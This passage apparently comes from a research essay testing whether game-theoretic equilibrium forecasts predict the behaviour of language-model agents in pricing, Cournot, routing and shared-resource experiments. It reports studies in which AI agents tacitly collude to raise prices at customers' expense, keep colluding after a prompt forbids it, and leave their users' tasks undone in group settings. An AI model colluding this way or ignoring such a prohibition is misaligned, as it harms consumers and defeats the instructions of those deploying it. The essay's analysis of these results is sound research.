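A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed while it plays, so it adapts through the text it reads. In a pricing experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each agent sees a table of the last 20 rounds and two notes of up to 40 words, a plan and an insight, that it wrote in the previous round. It then draws its reply at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to possible texts.

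| Condition in the concentration theorem | Do language-model agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agents respond to their accumulated payoff gradients | Fails in the deployments that researchers have analysed closely |
| Errors in the feedback average to zero | An experimenter can ensure this, but nobody has measured whether the agents' own errors average out in a strongly monotone game |
| The game and the learning rule stay the same | Holds within most experiments, fails when a developer replaces the model |
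| The next round depends only on the current state | Holds if the state includes the visible history and notes, fails if it means only running payoff totals |

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines such an update rule most closely. It fits a simple formula to the behavior of Gemini 3 Flash, which receives a summary of past profits every 25 rounds and chooses probabilities for 21 prices. According to this formula, the agent keeps much of its previous plan, puts more weight on prices that were recently profitable, and puts less weight on prices above the one it has mostly been charging. Lower prices carry no such penalty, and this asymmetry accounts for the downward drift in prices. The equilibrium in this market is at the bottom of the price range, so the bias happens to move prices towards it. In a game whose equilibrium lay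 above the starting point, the same bias could slow the agents' approach to equilibrium or keep them from reaching it.

One also cannot assume that these agents have low regret, which would at least keep the empirical distribution of play close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found cases in which pre-trained models have linear regret, meaning that their average regret per round does not fall to zero. The models in that study are now old, but the formula that Bichler and colleagues fitted to Gemini 3 Flash can also produce linear regret for certain fixed price sequences.

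The length of the visible history sets something like a minimum learning rate. Even a perfect average of the last 100 rounds of feedback, each with error variance σ², has an error variance of σ²/100, about the same as a running average with a constant learning rate of 0.02. With 20 rounds, the equivalent rate is about 0.1. Kang's theorem requires averaging out noise over longer periods, which the agent can do only if it stores useful totals in its notes.

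Sampling adds noise to the actions themselves. If the history and notes have a fixed maximum length, the prompt does not reveal the round number, and every permitted reply has some chance of appearing, then any sequence of prices and notes can replace the current one within a few dozen rounds. The process therefore has exactly one invariant distribution. That distribution need not lie near an equilibrium, and play may not approach it within a million rounds. Real setups may also violate the conditions. Lee's prompt includes the round number, and some systems never sample very unlikely replies.

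### The same Cournot game with two prompts

The most direct comparison with the concentration theorem comes from Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Two agents built on Gemini Pro choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and agent 1 earns

15x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂),

with the same formula for agent 2. Apart from a constant, the gradients are the same as in the two-firm market with noisy feedback, so the game is strongly monotone with λ = 1. The equilibrium is 5 units each, which earns each agent 25. If they cut back to 3.75 units each, they earn 28.1.

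When the prompt told the agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, they reached the Nash equilibrium. In one reported run with a prompt about total profit over all rounds, both agents instead reduced their output from 5 units. Agent 1 cut to 4 in round 2, agent 2 followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. Each agent's payoff gradient there is +3.75, so a gradient learner with γ = 0.1 would have raised its output by 0.375 in the next round, but the agents stayed at 3.75.

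The researchers then forced one agent to produce 5.625 units. The other raised its output to 5, slightly more than its best reply of 4.69, and returned to 3.75 after its opponent had cut output sharply. Near the end of a ten-round game, one agent gradually raised its output to 4.5 units, and in the last round the other produced 5.25, its exact best reply to that output.

These results don't contradict the theorem, since the agents remembered past rounds and cared about later ones. But the results show that strongly monotone payoffs alone don't justify forecasting 5 units when the agents are language models. A forecaster also needs to know the prompt and what the agents can observe. In games with more than two agents, cooperation broke down when the agents saw only total output, although that total is all they need to compute their payoffs. Yao and colleagues describe play in that case as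 somewhat erratic.

The experiment with a Kelly auction is less informative because the prompt included advice to establish low bids, signal cooperation and punish an opponent who bid high. The agents did reach low bids, but this mainly shows that they can carry out a plan.

Deshpande and Jacobson studied older models, including GPT-4, in Cournot markets where firms also invest to lower their costs. Prices sometimes reached 200 percent of the Nash price. (The abstract has "200% above", which would be three times the Nash price instead of twice.) The agents chose nearly optimal investments but produced far less than the equilibrium quantity, so a general inability to optimize is a less likely explanation for the high prices.

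### Pricing: the model, the history and the rivals

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) set the pattern for later experiments. Its GPT-4 agents played a two-firm pricing game for 300 rounds with instructions to maximize long-run profit. They soon charged more than the equilibrium price, by an amount that depended on seemingly harmless wording in the prompt.

Bichler and colleagues repeated this setup with Gemini 3 Flash and also found high prices. They then moved the agents to a more competitive market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, customers pay at most 0.36, and with two sellers the equilibrium prices are 0.126 or less. There, regularized learners that could calculate the profit each price would have earned settled near equilibrium within 10,000 rounds. Markets in which all the learners saw only their own profits took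 a median of 600,000 rounds to do so.

The language models' prices depended on the information they received. Agents that chose a price every round from a full history, including the rival's prices, kept most of the gains and left customers 15 percent of the available surplus. Agents that received summaries of their own results and set probabilities for each price for the next 25 or 50 rounds moved close to equilibrium, and customers kept 95 percent. In further tests in the original market, most of the difference came from the information. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, removed roughly half of the markup over the equilibrium price. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price had no such effect.

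When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different setups, prices often cycled. One agent held a high price while the other undercut it and took most of the profit. The first then briefly cut its price to win customers back before raising it again. In one such run, the price averaged 0.26 and the undercutting agent earned 71 percent of the profit. Forecasts of 0.126 and of stable collusion at 0.36 would both have been wrong. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling these cycles equilibria of the repeated game. Showing that they are would require a best-reply test like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied to Q-learning.

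Changing the model or its settings also changed the result. Two agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra kept the price at the maximum and split the profit equally when they answered without a separate reasoning step. With moderate reasoning, the price was still 0.34, but one agent earned 96 percent of the profit. These are single runs of 300 rounds, so they show only that such outcomes can occur.

Lee's experiment has more repetitions: 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of models. Four firms sell similar products at a unit cost of 1. The equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A firm that undercuts to 1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, so the temptation is strong. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as the settings allowed:

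| All four firms use | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT firms' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. No four-firm market with two or more GPT firms settled either. In mixed markets, the models that pushed prices up earned less than those that followed with slightly lower prices. Every market had the same payoffs and equilibrium, so an equilibrium forecast would have been the same for all of them.

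*Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of agents in a Cournot market with two goods, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

### Agents that make the same mistake

Two agents built on the same model share its training and may read nearly identical prompts. The concentration theorem allows correlated errors within a round but not a lasting bias. A bias from shared training would push many agents in the same direction.

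A Cournot market shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose N firms face a price slope of 1 and each misjudges its gradient by a constant amount βᵢ. Total supply then settles at

(β₁ + … + β_N)/(N + 1)

above its equilibrium value. If 100 firms are each wrong by 0.3 in random directions, the errors mostly cancel and total supply is typically off by 0.03. If all 100 overestimate by 0.3, it is off by 0.30. Adding more firms makes the first market more predictable and does nothing for the second.

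*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that a one-sentence warning led AI agents into a large shared error. Fifty GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When the researchers added a warning that others might follow the tip, almost all the agents took the same road. The average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

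In the traffic game with fast learners, the crowding averaged out to the equilibrium shares, but a shared misjudgment of what others will do may not average out.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents each send a job to resource A, which can complete six jobs, or resource B, which can complete two. After learning that A was working again, all nine Claude Haiku agents chose A in all 24 trials of one condition, so six jobs succeeded in each trial and B went unused. Each agent had a two-thirds chance of success at A but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B.

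A pure-strategy equilibrium would require some agents to choose differently from the others, which is hard for identical agents with identical prompts. If each agent instead chose A independently with probability three quarters, about 7.4 jobs would succeed on average. The agents could randomize this way through sampling, but they put nearly all their probability on one choice.

Shared resources can also go to waste because agents do too little. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested more recent models in 77 scenarios where each agent serves its own user and all share one resource. In one environment, 4 to 16 agents, each serving a researcher, share a computing budget for jobs of different importance. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved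 64 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

This shortfall is measured against the best possible outcome, which agents can miss at an equilibrium or far from one. Many of these agents did nothing even for their own users, which counts against reading the result as a bad equilibrium in which each agent looks after its own user at the group's expense. In another environment, where agents book urgent appointments at a full clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, although the patients' needs and the calendar stayed the same. A single agent acting for everyone succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that groups of current models can perform badly,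 but little evidence about whether equilibrium analysis would have predicted it.

### What 200 rounds can show

| Experiment | Models | Rounds | Did play settle? | How the results were compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Gemini Pro | About 10 | At cooperative quantities, until the end of the game approached | Exact quantities |
| Kang | Qwen 3.5-27B | At least 200 | Mostly, but unclear with noisy payoffs | Share of final rounds that match an equilibrium |
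| Lee | Four small models | 200 | Never with two or more GPT firms | Prices and profits |
| Bichler and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra | 300 to 2,000 | In some markets, while others cycled | Prices |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Five models | Separate episodes | Does not apply | Best possible outcome used instead |

None of these experiments establishes a long-run distribution. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets, four agents' attempts to raise prices failed until round 74, after which they charged the maximum price to the end. In another, a language model kept its price high for about 200 rounds, then stopped, and prices fell. Ending the first experiment after 50 rounds or the second after 150 would have led to the wrong conclusion. How either market would behave after 10,000 rounds is unknown.

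Short experiments can still refute a short-term equilibrium forecast, and several of these do. But they cannot show whether agents that start far from equilibrium slowly drift towards it, or whether agents that start near it stay there.

### A test of the equilibrium forecast

The two-firm Cournot market from the earlier cases would suit a longer experiment because theory gives exact figures for comparison. Each firm produces 3 units in equilibrium and 2.25 under cooperation. Gradient learners with γ = 0.1 and an error variance of 1 spend about 96 percent of rounds within 0.5 of equilibrium. The cooperative profile is 1.06 from equilibrium.

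After each round, the experimenters would tell each agent how much one more unit would have changed its profit, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0, 1 or 2. In half of the pairs, each agent would see only its own results and try to maximize profit in the current round. In the other half, each agent would also see its rival's output and try to maximize total profit. This would separate the effect of noise from the effect of memory and patience. In an additional group, both agents in a pair would receive the same error, to imitate a shared source of information.

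Each pair would play 5,000 rounds without knowing the round number or when the game ends. Some pairs would start at zero output, some at equilibrium and some at 4.5 units each. If the three groups' distributions of play do not converge, the starting point still affects play, and no single long-run forecast is justified yet.

To estimate the pull, the experimenters would regress the change in output from one round to the next on the current distance from equilibrium, separately for total output and for the difference between the firms' outputs. For the gradient learners above, the difference shrinks by an average of 10 percent per round. An estimate of this rate would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point with 5,000 rounds, compared with 6 points with 200. Long runs improve estimates of the share of time near equilibrium even more, because successive rounds are correlated. If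 the correlation is 0.9, 5,000 rounds provide about as much information as 260 independent observations, and 200 rounds provide about as much as 10.

The experimenters should also replace one agent's output from time to time, for example with 5 units instead of 3. If its rival is a gradient learner, the rival would produce less because the extra output has lowered the price, whereas a rival that punishes would produce more. This difference determines whether the forecaster solved the game the agents are playing, and ordinary fluctuations around equilibrium might not reveal it.

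In round 2,501, the experimenters would replace the model behind one agent in half of the pairs and keep that agent's history and notes. The payoffs would stay the same, so an equilibrium forecast would not change. If play returns to around 3 units, the forecast will have held despite a change that real deployments will undergo. If play moves to 2.25 units, or stops settling, as it did in Lee's markets with two GPT firms, a forecast for these agents has to specify the model as well as the game.

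Twenty pairs would require 200,000 replies for each combination of settings, slightly more than the 176,000 in Lee's whole experiment. The seven combinations described here would require 1.4 million replies.
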